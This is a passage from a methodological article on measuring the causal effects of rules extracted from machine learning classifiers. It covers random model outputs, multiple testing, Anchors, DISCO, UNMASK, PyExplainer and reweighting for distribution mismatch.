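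Repeated queries raise a similar issue when the model's answers are random. Language models often choose each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the candidates, so the same prompt can produce different labels. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds that hardware can also make outputs vary, and criticises evaluators for often treating language models as deterministic. Random answers don't invalidate the binomial formula if each arm contains n separate contexts and the investigator queries each one once. If she queries each of n contexts m times in both arms, the variance of the estimated effect has two parts:

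Variance = (variance of the effect between contexts)/n + (average variance from random answers)/(n × m)

More repetitions reduce only the second part, which is zero for a deterministic model. Now suppose each percentage in the refund table is the probability that the model labels any one review of that kind negative. A calm review then has a 50% chance of being labeled negative with the mention and a 30% chance without it. The first part is zero because the mention adds 20 points to the probability for every review. With 200 reviews, one query in each arm gives a standard error of 0.039, and ten in each arm reduce it to 0.012.

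In this example, with one query in each arm, about 55 reviews would gain a negative label and about 15 would lose one. The 15 losses come entirely from randomness in the model's answers, because the mention doesn't lower the probability of a negative label for any review. Counting label changes in either direction would therefore exaggerate the effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) raises a related objection to measuring how far an edit moves a model's output, because models may respond to any change in a prompt. It recommends comparing the edit with a "benign" one that shouldn't affect the output.

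*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) accounts for randomness in a model's answers by sampling many responses instead of comparing one pair. It estimates how far the distribution of responses has shifted and tests whether the shift could be due to chance. The method works on free text as well as labels because it converts responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. But a shift in free text needn't be towards any label in the rule, so the binomial estimator is a more direct way to measure shifts towards those labels.

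### Choosing among many rules

Extraction methods can produce hundreds or thousands of candidate rules, and investigators tend to report the ones with the largest estimated effects. If 1,000 rules have no effect, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% level. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.047, the largest of the 1,000 will typically be about 0.15. Selection also inflates the estimates for rules that do have an effect, because a rule is more likely to reach the top of the list when its error is positive.

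The simplest protection is to use different contexts for choosing rules and for estimating their effects. The investigator might pick the best 20 rules on her first 200 reviews, then estimate their effects on 200 new reviews. The errors in the new estimates didn't affect which rules she chose, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. In most sciences, splitting the data this way leaves only half of it for the final estimate. An investigator with access to the model can avoid this loss if she can find more reviews, though she has to run extra queries. Repeating the original queries wouldn't help, since a deterministic model would return the same labels and therefore the same errors.

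She may also want to limit the proportion of false findings in a long list. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 rules have real effects and that her test detects 80 of them. It will also pass about 45 of the other 900, so 36% of the rules on her list will be false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected value of this proportion. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.10 × i/1,000, where i is its rank. Accepting every rule up to that point keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10%. If she accepts 60 rules, for example, all of them have p-values of 0.006 or less.

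This guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but tests on the same reviews may be related in other ways. A stricter version allows for any dependence by dividing the thresholds by about 7.5 when there are 1,000 rules. Neither version corrects the inflated estimates, so she still needs new contexts to measure effect sizes.

Budhathoki and colleagues address the problem during the search. They too estimate an average causal effect, but they take G1 and G0 from the data. For example, if the condition is "dosage ≥ 450", they weight each dosage by how often it occurs in comparable cases.

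To estimate the effect, they divide the cases into groups that are alike in the known confounders, such as patients with the same blood group. In each group they calculate:

Score = (share₁ − share₀) − β/(2√n₁) − β/(2√n₀)

Here n₁ cases satisfy the rule and n₀ don't, and β sets the confidence level, with β = 2 giving about 95%. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, each penalty is the largest margin of error possible for a share based on n cases. The estimator also adds two imaginary cases to each side, one with the outcome and one without, so the score remains defined when a rule covers every case in a group or none. The final score is an average over the groups, weighted by their size.

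With β = 2, the two arms of the refund experiment give a score of about 0.06. A rule that covers only five inputs, all negative, would score −0.12 if 217 of the 395 other inputs were also negative, even though its raw difference of 0.45 is more than twice that of the refund rule. The score is useful for ranking rules, but it is low by design and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the effect. Even as a lower limit for the refund rule, it is more cautious than the 0.11 from the ordinary interval for independent arms.

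Budhathoki and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with six yes/no variables, only one of which affected the outcome. They drew 100 samples at each of several sizes between 100 and 3,000 cases and searched each sample for the best rule. The highest-scoring rules had true effects closer to the best possible than the rules with the largest raw differences did. As the samples grew, the search soon found the correct one-condition rule almost every time.

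On data about Titanic passengers, the rule that women in first or second class survived scored highest, at 0.576. Adding "no more than two parents or children aboard" gave 0.573, and a similar limit on siblings and spouses gave 0.572. Budhathoki and colleagues see these two rules as support for the adage "women and children first". But the first rule covers 19.07% of the passengers and the second 18.85%, so the extra condition excludes very few women. The penalty, which protects against small samples, does not prevent superfluous conditions.

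Because their data are observational, Budhathoki and colleagues also need strong causal assumptions. The outcome must not affect the variables in the rules, and those variables must not affect one another or the known confounders. Hidden factors must not affect them either. In the Titanic data, they left out passengers' titles because sex affects title. An investigator who edits inputs and queries a model doesn't need these assumptions, but she could still use the penalty to rank a long list of candidate rules.

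### How Anchors estimates precision

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) also has to compare many rules, but it can generate as many altered copies of an input as it needs. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with similar words of the same part of speech. For a table, it keeps the values that the rule requires and takes the rest from a random row of real data.

At each stage of its search, Anchors has to find the candidate rules with the highest precision, which is the share of copies satisfying the rule that also keep the original label. Giving every candidate the same number of queries would waste most of the queries on clearly poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and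 each query is a play that wins if the copy keeps its label.

Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate rule. In its simplest form, it repeatedly samples one copy for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when the first rule's lower limit is no more than a set tolerance below the second rule's upper limit. Ribeiro and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, and keep the best ten rules at each stage instead of one.

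A rule also has to reach a precision of 0.95. If the interval for its precision includes 0.95, the algorithm samples more copies until the whole interval lies above or below 0.95. It then returns the passing rule with the largest coverage. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

Precision is computed only from inputs where the rule's condition holds, so Anchors can reject a rule that has a real effect and accept one that has almost none. For example, mentioning a refund has an effect of 0.20, but Anchors would reject the refund rule because the share of negative labels when the condition holds is 0.75, below the threshold of 0.95.

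In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model answers questions about a photograph of a dog. Anchors finds that the single word "What" is enough for the answer "dog", even in a nonsensical question such as "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" This reveals a serious fault in the model, but the precision of "What" doesn't measure how much the word contributes to the answer. To measure that, we would need to know how often the model answers "dog" to similar questions without "What".

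An investigator can estimate the missing arm by sampling copies that break the rule. She can also calculate it if she knows the share of all copies that keep the label:

Share without the condition = (overall share − coverage × precision)/(1 − coverage)

If the overall share is 0.85, a rule with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12 has a share of 0.83 in the missing arm, so its effect is 0.14. This effect is causal only if copies that meet the rule's condition have the same distribution of contexts as copies that don't. Copies of a sentence may satisfy this requirement if each word varies independently, but rows of real data generally won't, because features that accompany the condition will be rarer in rows that don't meet it.

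Zhang and colleagues also check their rules using only inputs that contain the phrase. But they choose contexts that the model scores close to 50/50 without the phrase, which roughly substitutes for the second arm.

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people predict what a model would do, rather than to measure effects, and precision suits that aim. In a study with 26 users, those who had seen one anchor for an income model were right in 100% of the predictions they chose to make, compared with 68% for those who had seen an explanation from LIME, which gives each feature a weight. The anchor users made predictions for only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME users, because they recognised when the rule didn't apply.

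### Scores, regressions and doubly robust estimates

Many classifiers return a score as well as a label, such as a 0.62 probability that a review is negative. The investigator can then average the change in the score, as *CEBaB* (2022) does when it defines a concept's effect as the expected change in a model's output. This can detect changes that don't alter the label. If a mention of a refund raises a review's score from 0.55 to 0.95, the label stays negative and the binomial estimator records no change. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the label, though the score barely moves. The two methods estimate different quantities, so the investigator should use whichever output people act on.

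She could also average the change in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is larger than one from 0.50 to 0.60, which makes sense if she cares how rarely the model makes exceptions. But the effect on the odds over all reviews can differ from the effect in every subgroup. Suppose a mention raises the probability of a negative label from 0.1 to 0.5 in half of all reviews and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the other half. It multiplies the odds by 9 in each half. Over all reviews, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. Confounding doesn't cause this gap, since both arms contain the same reviews. The difference in probability is 0.4 in each half and 0.4 overall, which makes it easier to report. Log-odds are also infinite when a share is 0 or 1, as it is for angry reviews with a refund mention.

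An investigator who wants to test several conditions can vary them all at once. To test five complaints, such as refunds and late delivery, separate experiments with 400 queries each would take 2,000 queries. She could instead write 400 reviews, tossing a coin for each complaint in each review to decide whether to include it, and fit a linear regression of the label on the five yes/no variables. Each coefficient compares about 200 reviews that contain a complaint with about 200 that don't, so its standard error is similar to that of a separate experiment with independent arms.

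Varying all the complaints at once changes the context distribution. The coefficient for refunds now averages over reviews in which each of the other complaints appears half the time, and real reviews rarely contain so many complaints. The regression can also hide interactions between conditions. If a model returns 1 whenever A or B is true, both coefficients will be about 0.5. Adding the product of A and B to the regression gives coefficients of 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the product, which shows that either condition is enough by itself.

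A regression can be more flexible about context. Lundborg and Pfister (2026), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, study data in which the features are shares of a whole, such as the proportions of different bacteria in a sample. One model they use is partially linear, meaning that the outcome is a constant effect of the change plus any function of the remaining information. Machine learning can estimate that function, so the investigator doesn't have to specify its shape. But a single constant can't describe an effect that varies between contexts, as when mentioning a refund changes the outcome only in calm reviews.

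Lundborg and Pfister's general definition doesn't need this constant. It subtracts the average outcome before a perturbation from the average after it, then divides by the share of inputs that the perturbation changes. In the refund example, adding a mention wherever one is missing raises the share of negative labels from 65% to 75% but changes only half the reviews. Dividing 0.10 by 0.5 gives 0.20, the average effect on the reviews that originally had no mention.

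Doubly robust estimators combine a regression with weights. The investigator uses the regression to predict the output for each context in both arms, then corrects the predictions using the observed outputs. The weight of each correction depends on how likely that context was to be in the arm where she observed it. In large samples, the estimate approaches the true effect if either the predictions or the probabilities behind the weights are right. *Average Treatment Effect Estimation* explains that with a yes/no outcome, the result is a difference between two probabilities. The binomial estimator measures the same quantity.

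When the investigator assigns contexts to arms by tossing a coin, she knows the probabilities are 1/2, so even poor predictions won't bias the result in large samples. Good predictions make it more precise. In the refund example with separate reviews in each arm, adjusting for whether a review is angry or calm reduces the standard error from 0.047 to 0.039. Using every review in both arms reduces it further, to 0.032, and makes the regression unnecessary. Each prediction plus its correction then equals the model's actual label, so the doubly robust estimate is just the paired difference.

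Doubly robust methods are most useful when nobody can query the model and only its past predictions are available. *Double-robust and efficient methods for estimating the causal effects* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2020) develops such methods for observational data with no unmeasured confounding. With text, meeting that assumption requires a good numerical description of everything except the mention. Lin and colleagues show that a poor description biases the estimate by leaving out relevant parts of the text. Double robustness protects against errors in the regression or the weights, but it can't recover information that is missing from both.

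*CauSec* (2026), which studies what affects the performance of tools that look for security flaws in software, checks its main results with regression adjustment and a doubly robust estimator. It also runs a placebo test, replacing the supposed cause with one that has no real connection to the outcome. The estimated effect should be close to zero, and a large estimate would reveal a fault in the procedure. If the placebo is assigned at random, however, passing the test doesn't rule out confounding of the real cause, because a random placebo has no confounders.

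## Studies that extract rules and then perturb inputs

Both arms of the refund experiment contain the same reviews. Published studies that test extracted rules on edited inputs often leave out one arm or use different contexts in the two arms. Some add a rule's condition to new contexts, which mainly tests whether the condition is sufficient for the output. Others edit inputs that meet the condition so that they no longer do, which mainly tests whether it is necessary.

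### How DISCO finds and tests rules

DISCO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, searches for shortcuts, which are phrases that lead a classifier to a label regardless of the rest of the text. It then adds these phrases to new contexts. They tested it on four datasets with two labels each: film reviews (Movies), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), passages with a question and a proposed answer (MultiRC), and documents that may or may not be relevant to a claim about climate change (CLIMATE-FEVER).

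DISCO first collects frequent word sequences from the training data. On Movies, these are sequences of 4 to 10 words that occur in at least 20 reviews, and on SST-2, they are sequences of 2 to 10 words that occur in at least 100 sentences. In the other two datasets, each pattern pairs a sequence from the question or claim with one from the document, and the pair must occur at least 200 times.

It then measures how strongly each pattern goes with one of the model's predicted labels, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

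NPMI = log[P(label | phrase) / P(label)] / −log P(phrase and label)

In the refund example, the model labels 65% of all reviews as negative, and 90% of those that mention a refund. Reviews that both mention a refund and are labeled negative make up 45% of the total, which gives an NPMI of 0.41. If angry wording had been equally common in reviews with and without a mention, the NPMI would have been only 0.15. A high score can therefore come largely from confounding, so DISCO needs a further step.

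In that step, DISCO inserts the phrase into "neutral" contexts, for which the model gives both labels a probability close to 0.5. It keeps the rule if the average prediction for the rule's label is above 0.7.

| Dataset | Frequent patterns | Left after the NPMI filter | Final rules | Share of tested patterns that passed | Average words per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 | 68% | 4.2 |
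| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 | 25% | 2.2 |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 | 98% | 7.3 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 | 97% | 4.4 |

The test on neutral contexts rejected three quarters of the candidates on SST-2 but almost none on MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER. Nearly all the correlated patterns in those two datasets may be shortcuts, or the splicing itself may produce the label. All three of the MultiRC rules that Zhang and colleagues give as examples predict "false", and one example splices "of the world trade center" into a passage about floodplains. An irrelevant phrase might make any proposed answer look wrong. Splicing in random phrases of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a control.

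As evidence that the test improves the rules, Zhang and colleagues compare the 15 rules with the highest coverage before and after the test. They check whether two other explanation methods, LIME and ExPred, also rank the words in these rules as important. Agreement with ExPred rose from 0.779 to 0.824 on SST-2 and by less than 0.02 on Movies and MultiRC. Agreement with LIME barely changed on SST-2, rose slightly on MultiRC and fell slightly on Movies. The differences are small, and LIME's rankings are only estimates of what matters to the model.

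### Starting from one half

Without the phrase, the label's average probability on the neutral contexts is near 0.5, so this value can replace the missing control condition. If adding the phrase raises the average to 0.7, its effect on these contexts is roughly 0.2.

That reading assumes that "average prediction" means an average probability. It could also mean the share of texts that receive the label, in which case a much weaker phrase would pass. Suppose DISCO accepts contexts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. A phrase that adds 0.21 to the log-odds would give every context the rule's label, for a score of 1, but would raise a probability of 0.50 only to 0.55.

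Even with average probabilities, the model's output is easiest to change in neutral contexts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98 and 0.05 only to 0.13. The weakest phrase that could pass DISCO's test adds about 0.85. If it adds the same amount in every context, it raises a scathing review's probability of a positive label from 0.05 to 0.11, and the label stays negative. A rule can therefore pass the test even if its phrase rarely changes the label of a real review.

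Zhang and colleagues reasonably chose neutral contexts to keep other influential phrases from affecting the result. Their choice of Q suits measuring a phrase's effect when the rest of the text gives the model little information, but it doesn't give the average effect over ordinary reviews.

Zhang and colleagues argue that P(label | phrase) and P(label | do(phrase)) will differ if the association comes from the text's overall meaning, but DISCO doesn't compare the two. It only requires the second to be above 0.7, so the refund rule would pass on the original 200 reviews even though its probabilities are 0.90 and 0.75. DISCO also gives no interval for its averages, so a score of 0.80 from 20 contexts would pass even though the true share could easily be below 0.7.

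Many of the spliced texts are ungrammatical, such as "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released". In another, "generic slasher - movie nonsense , this film s not without style", the stray "s" suggests that "this film" replaced part of "but it's". If so, the edit also removed "but", which signals the shift from criticism to praise. The change in the model's output would then combine the effect of adding "this film" with the effect of losing "but".

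Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say that taking contexts only from the training data limits their range, and that keeping only neutral ones narrows it further and may make the contexts unlike the training data. They leave better ways of generating contexts to future work. They also tested only unbroken sequences of words, although their theory allows gaps. They don't try to separate spurious reasons from genuine ones.

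### Planted phrases and human ratings

To test whether DISCO can recover known shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues planted phrases in the training data. For example, they put "ike hurricane october precipitation" at the start of some film reviews, most of them positive, and "acceptable retrieval conditional" at the start of others, most of them negative. They added phrases to either 20% or 80% of the training texts, and either 60% or 90% of the texts with a given phrase had its associated label. The test texts contained no planted phrases.

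When both percentages were high, DISCO found all the planted phrases on every dataset except SST-2. A strong link between phrase and label helped more than a high contamination rate, and the NPMI formula may explain this difference. The table gives the score of a planted phrase, assuming that the two labels are equally common, each label's phrase appears in half of the contaminated texts, and the model reproduces the training labels.

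| Share of training texts contaminated | NPMI if 60% have the phrase's label | NPMI if 90% have the phrase's label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.58 |

With a 60% link, even very common phrases score close to zero, so the NPMI filter may well discard them before DISCO splices them into any input. The model may also have learned little from such a weak link, leaving no shortcut to find. The experiment therefore tests the filter at least as much as the perturbations. It also measures only how many planted phrases DISCO finds, not how many of its other rules are false.

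The paper is inconsistent about how the planted phrases affected the models. Its abstract reports that DISCO detected all of them on MultiRC and that they led to an 18.8% drop in performance, but the body says that adding them had "minimal effect" on test performance. The two statements might refer to different settings. Neither result measures the effect of a planted phrase on a prediction, because the test texts don't contain the phrases. Zhang and colleagues could have measured this effect directly by adding each phrase to clean test texts and counting the predicted labels that changed.

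Zhang and colleagues also asked four machine learning developers to judge whether rules from uncontaminated data were "wrong reasons", meaning unintelligible or implausible. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The raters agreed completely on MultiRC, where one of the patterns was "? I!". For an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on SST-2, kappa was −0.041. Zhang and colleagues attribute this low agreement to very short rules such as "n't" → negative, which one person may see as a sensible clue and another as a mistake. These ratings can help someone decide which rules to fix, but people can't tell by reading a rule whether its phrase affects the model.

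### Testing a rule on the data that produced it

In *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) compare inputs that meet a condition with inputs that don't. They study recommender systems that take the last five items in a person's history and suggest a sixth. Their rules have the form "because you bought this item, the model recommends that one".

For each user, they generate 500 altered histories with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a history into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Adding a little noise to those numbers produces a similar history with some items changed. They submit the altered histories to the recommender and record its suggestions.

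A second model learns rules from these results. It gives a weight to each pair of a past item and a recommended item, and calculates the probability of a recommendation from the sum of the five past items' weights, discounting each by 30% for every step back in time. It then chooses the weights that maximize the probability of the recommendations that occurred. But the objective includes only these recommendations, so a pair's weight doesn't fall when the past item is present and the recommender suggests something else. An item that the generator rarely replaces could therefore get a large weight just because it is often present.

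Xu and colleagues then check each rule by asking whether the recommendation is more likely when the item is present than when it is absent:

P(recommendation | do(item)) > P(recommendation | do(no item))

They tested three recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and office product purchases from Amazon. Between 90% and 99% of the rules passed, depending on the recommender, the dataset and how many candidate rules they considered for each user.

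A pass rate above 90% doesn't by itself show that the rules are real, because Xu and colleagues estimate both probabilities from the same altered histories that produced the rules. If none of the five items in a history had any effect, each would still show a positive difference about half the time by chance. If the differences were also independent, the largest of the five would be positive 31 times in 32. Xu and colleagues don't choose rules by the size of this difference, so the chance pass rate for their method could be lower. They note that with only one altered history per user, every rule would pass.

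The check also treats all positive differences alike, so a rise from 0.300 to 0.301 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Xu and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to justify their sample of 500 histories, because it guarantees with 95% confidence that an estimated probability is within 0.1 of the truth. That guarantee applies to a proportion calculated from all 500 histories. If only 50 of them lack the item, the inequality gives only 50% confidence that the probability estimated from those 50 is within 0.1 of the truth.

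Generating 500 new histories to test the rules would remove the problem of luck, but not confounding. The autoencoder can change several items at once, so histories without a given item may also lack the items that usually accompany it. Suppose a recommender suggests *Pulp Fiction* whenever film B is in the history and ignores film A. The generator tends to keep or replace the two films together:

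| Films in the altered history | Number of histories | Recommends *Pulp Fiction* |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 300 | Yes |
| A only | 50 | No |
| B only | 50 | Yes |
| Neither | 100 | No |

The recommendation follows 86% of the histories with A and 33% of those without it, so A passes the check despite having no effect. A new sample from the same generator would give roughly the same result. Xu and colleagues argue that the altered histories count as interventions because they weren't in the original data. But the generator intervenes on the whole history, and the rule is about one item. Testing A would require replacing it while keeping the other four items, which takes one extra query per replacement.

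Xu and colleagues also report that their method produces an explanation for at least 95% of recommendations, compared with 7% to 14% for rules based on which items people buy together. They call this percentage "fidelity", but it doesn't measure how often the explanations are right.

### Breaking the rule's condition

In *PyExplainer*, Pornprasit, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2021) make this kind of single-feature change. They study models that predict whether a commit, a set of changes to a program's code, will introduce a defect. To explain a prediction, they create 2,000 artificial commits similar to the original, label them with the model, and fit a regression whose terms include if-then rules. A typical rule is "more than 100 changed lines → defect".

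They then change the commit's features so that it breaks the rule. If a commit has 120 changed lines, the rule's threshold is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, they change the 120 to 80, which is one standard deviation below the threshold. They leave the other features alone and query the model again. They did this for every test commit that the model had correctly predicted to be defective in two open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt. The change reversed 84% of a random forest's predictions in both projects, and 69% and 67% of a logistic regression's predictions.

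The predicted probability of a defect also fell, by 30% for the random forests. Because each commit acts as its own control, this test avoids the confounding in the recommender study. It also examines what happens when the rule's condition fails, which DISCO does not. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes the test in a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations.

The 84% is an average effect over commits already predicted to be defective. Those predictions can only stay the same or change to "clean", so any edit that changes a prediction will appear to have an effect in the expected direction. Moving a feature not in the rule by the same number of standard deviations would show how many predictions change anyway.

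The size of the change matters too. Pornprasit and colleagues describe their data as highly skewed, and in skewed data the standard deviation can be larger than the threshold. With a standard deviation of 300 lines, the edited commit in the example above would have −200 changed lines. They say one standard deviation is only an example and experts should choose the actual value. In a demonstration of their software, they change three features of a commit together and the predicted risk falls from 94% to 28%, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. One of the changes reduces the number of reviewers from 3 to 2, although the displayed rule links fewer than 3 reviewers to defects.

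*J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models trained as classifiers. It deletes the words that a rule points to, deletes the same number of random words from the same text, and compares the changes in the classifier's output. This controls for the effect of deleting words in general. The test is still easy to pass, since many of the random words will be ones like "the" and "of". *J-Miner* acknowledges that deleting words may change several pieces of evidence at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

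### Automatic edits in both arms

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is the closest successor to DISCO. It prompts a language model to suggest patterns, instead of counting phrases, and to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code can express rules that a phrase can't, such as "the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first". The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part, with a correction for multiple testing.

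For each surviving pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the classifier's probabilities for the original and rewritten texts, and report the mean change with a 95% interval. A pattern counts as verified if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than a set minimum and the change is statistically significant.

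They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, trained on sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns, they verified nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the patterns are listed below, with odds ratios that divide the odds of the label with the pattern by the odds without it. The listed changes seem to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's change for the third pattern was under 3 points.

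| Pattern → label | Odds ratio in the data | Change in the label's probability after removal (points) | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words → implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence → contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second → contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
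| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second → contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratios describe the training data, so they are the same for both classifiers and couldn't have shown that RoBERTa doesn't use a pattern that BERT uses. The last row is poor evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's other conclusion, which is true in general, that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The row's change of −7.4 points is larger than the one in the row above, so the pattern must have failed because its change wasn't statistically significant. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few texts to detect an effect.

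The evidence for the word-overlap patterns is better. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to depend less on the verified patterns, its accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words are misleading.

UNMASK verified none of the sentiment patterns it tested, five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB film reviews. Most were lists of words such as "stupid" or "excellent", and removing them changed the average probability by less than one point. UNMASK concludes that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. A more likely explanation is the choice of G0, the ways of breaking the condition. UNMASK's edits must preserve the correct label, so the natural way to remove "stupid" from a hostile review is to replace it with another insulting word. The classifier could depend heavily on insulting words and still give the same answer. This also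 explains how DISCO could find 17 rules on SST-2 where UNMASK found none. DISCO compares a phrase with an undecided context, while UNMASK compares it with other wording that has the same sentiment.

Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the accepted edits by hand and found that 94 preserved the correct label. If the other six changed the label and the classifier's output shifted fully to the new one, they could account for as much as 6 points of an average change. That is small compared with the 15 points for shared words, but nearly as large as the smallest effects in the table.

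The largest effects come from a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Removing terms such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, and removing frequent uses of "you" lowered it by 39.7. But when a comment contains several of the patterns, the editing model removes them together, and the estimate for each pattern includes the whole change. A comment that repeats "you" and also says "idiot" loses both, so much of the 39.7-point drop may come from removing insults. Ravuru and Srivastava call these figures upper bounds on each pattern's own effect, which is correct as long as the other patterns push the classifier in the same direction. They also ran a stricter test that removes one pattern and keeps the rest. Nine of the ten patterns passed it for BERT. The exception was interjections, even though removing them along with other patterns had lowered the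 probability by 24.3 points.

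## When the perturbed inputs come from the wrong distribution

An investigator who edits inputs also chooses which inputs to test, and she can choose badly even if she makes each edit carefully. She may test contexts in the wrong proportions, for example by using mostly calm reviews when the question is about angry ones. She may create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on or receives in use. Or she may break a dependence between features, for example by marking a male patient as pregnant. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

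### Contexts with the wrong weights

Suppose a model has two yes/no inputs, s and z, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The rule's condition is that s is 1, and z is the context. When z is 0, switching s from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of +1. When z is 1, the same switch lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. If q is the share of contexts with z = 1, the average causal effect is:

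Effect = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

The effect is +0.6 when q = 0.2 and −0.6 when q = 0.8. An investigator who wants the effect in the first population but draws contexts from the second will get the sign wrong, even though the arms share the same contexts and the edits change only s.

We can work out how large such an error could be. Let Q be the context distribution the question is about, and P the one she uses in both arms. Let d(c) be the effect in context c, meaning the mean output with the condition met minus the mean output with it broken. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, d(c) lies between −1 and 1. Then:

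Error = Σ d(c) × [P(c) − Q(c)]

|Error| ≤ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)| = 2 × TV(P, Q)

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no contexts in common. In the example, P gives z = 1 a probability of 0.8 and Q gives it 0.2, so the distance is 0.6 and the error can't exceed 1.2. The actual error is the difference between +0.6 and −0.6, which is also 1.2.

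The bound is often too pessimistic, because few models reverse their response completely between contexts. P and Q both add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every d(c) doesn't change the error. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest effects gives a tighter bound:

|Error| ≤ (largest effect − smallest effect) × TV(P, Q)

The error therefore vanishes if the effect is the same in every context, meaning there is no interaction between the condition and the context. In the original refund example, a mention adds 20 points to angry and calm reviews alike, so any mixture of the two gives an effect of 0.20. In the variant where a mention adds nothing to angry reviews and 40 points to calm ones, the effect depends on the mixture. Using only the reviews that originally mentioned a refund raises the angry share from 50% to 80%, a distance of 0.3, and lowers the effect from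 0.20 to 0.08. The bound is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the difference between the two effects.

A constant effect protects her estimate only if both arms come from the same wrong distribution, which wasn't true of the two groups in the original comparison of unedited reviews. The effect also has to be constant on the scale she reports, because an effect that is constant in log-odds isn't constant in probability, as DISCO's neutral contexts showed.

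If she discovers the mistake afterwards, she can often correct it without new queries by weighting each context by Q(c)/P(c). Suppose she drew 200 contexts, 160 with z = 1 and 40 with z = 0, but wants the effect in a population where only 20% have z = 1. Each of the 40 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each of the 160 gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted mean is (40 × 4 − 160 × 0.25)/200 = 0.6, which is the correct effect for that population. The estimate loses precision because 40 contexts now carry 80% of the weight. By a standard approximation, it is about as precise as an estimate from 62 equally weighted contexts.

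Reweighting fails when there is no overlap. If all 200 contexts had z = 1, her estimate would be −1 and no set of weights could change it. Reweighting also fails if she doesn't know which features of the context matter, or didn't record them. She can reweight reviews by length, but that won't help much if the effect of a refund mention depends on whether the review is sarcastic.

### Inputs the model never meets

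A model's output far from its training data depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, attribute a common fault in perturbation methods to this extrapolation. Permuting a feature means shuffling one column of a table so that each row receives another row's value. The column keeps its distribution but loses its relationship with the other columns. In their example, permuting pregnancy in a table that also records gender makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

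They demonstrated the problem with random forests trained on 200 points. The two features, x₁ and x₂, had a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. On a plot of the two features, the points lie close to a diagonal line. Permuting x₂ moves many of them towards the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other is low.

A tree in a random forest cuts this plot into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner contains points from only one end of the diagonal, and which end depends on whether the tree cut on x₁ or x₂. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore vary with x₂, although the outcome doesn't depend on x₂. The predictions of neural networks trained on the same kind of data instead varied much more from one network to another in the corners than near the data.

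In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 cases, Hooker and Mentch knew each feature's true coefficient. When all the features were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models ranked the features correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation made forests and networks rank them above three other features with the same coefficient, and frequently above one with a coefficient 20% larger. Linear models still ranked the features correctly, because they extrapolate in a straight line.

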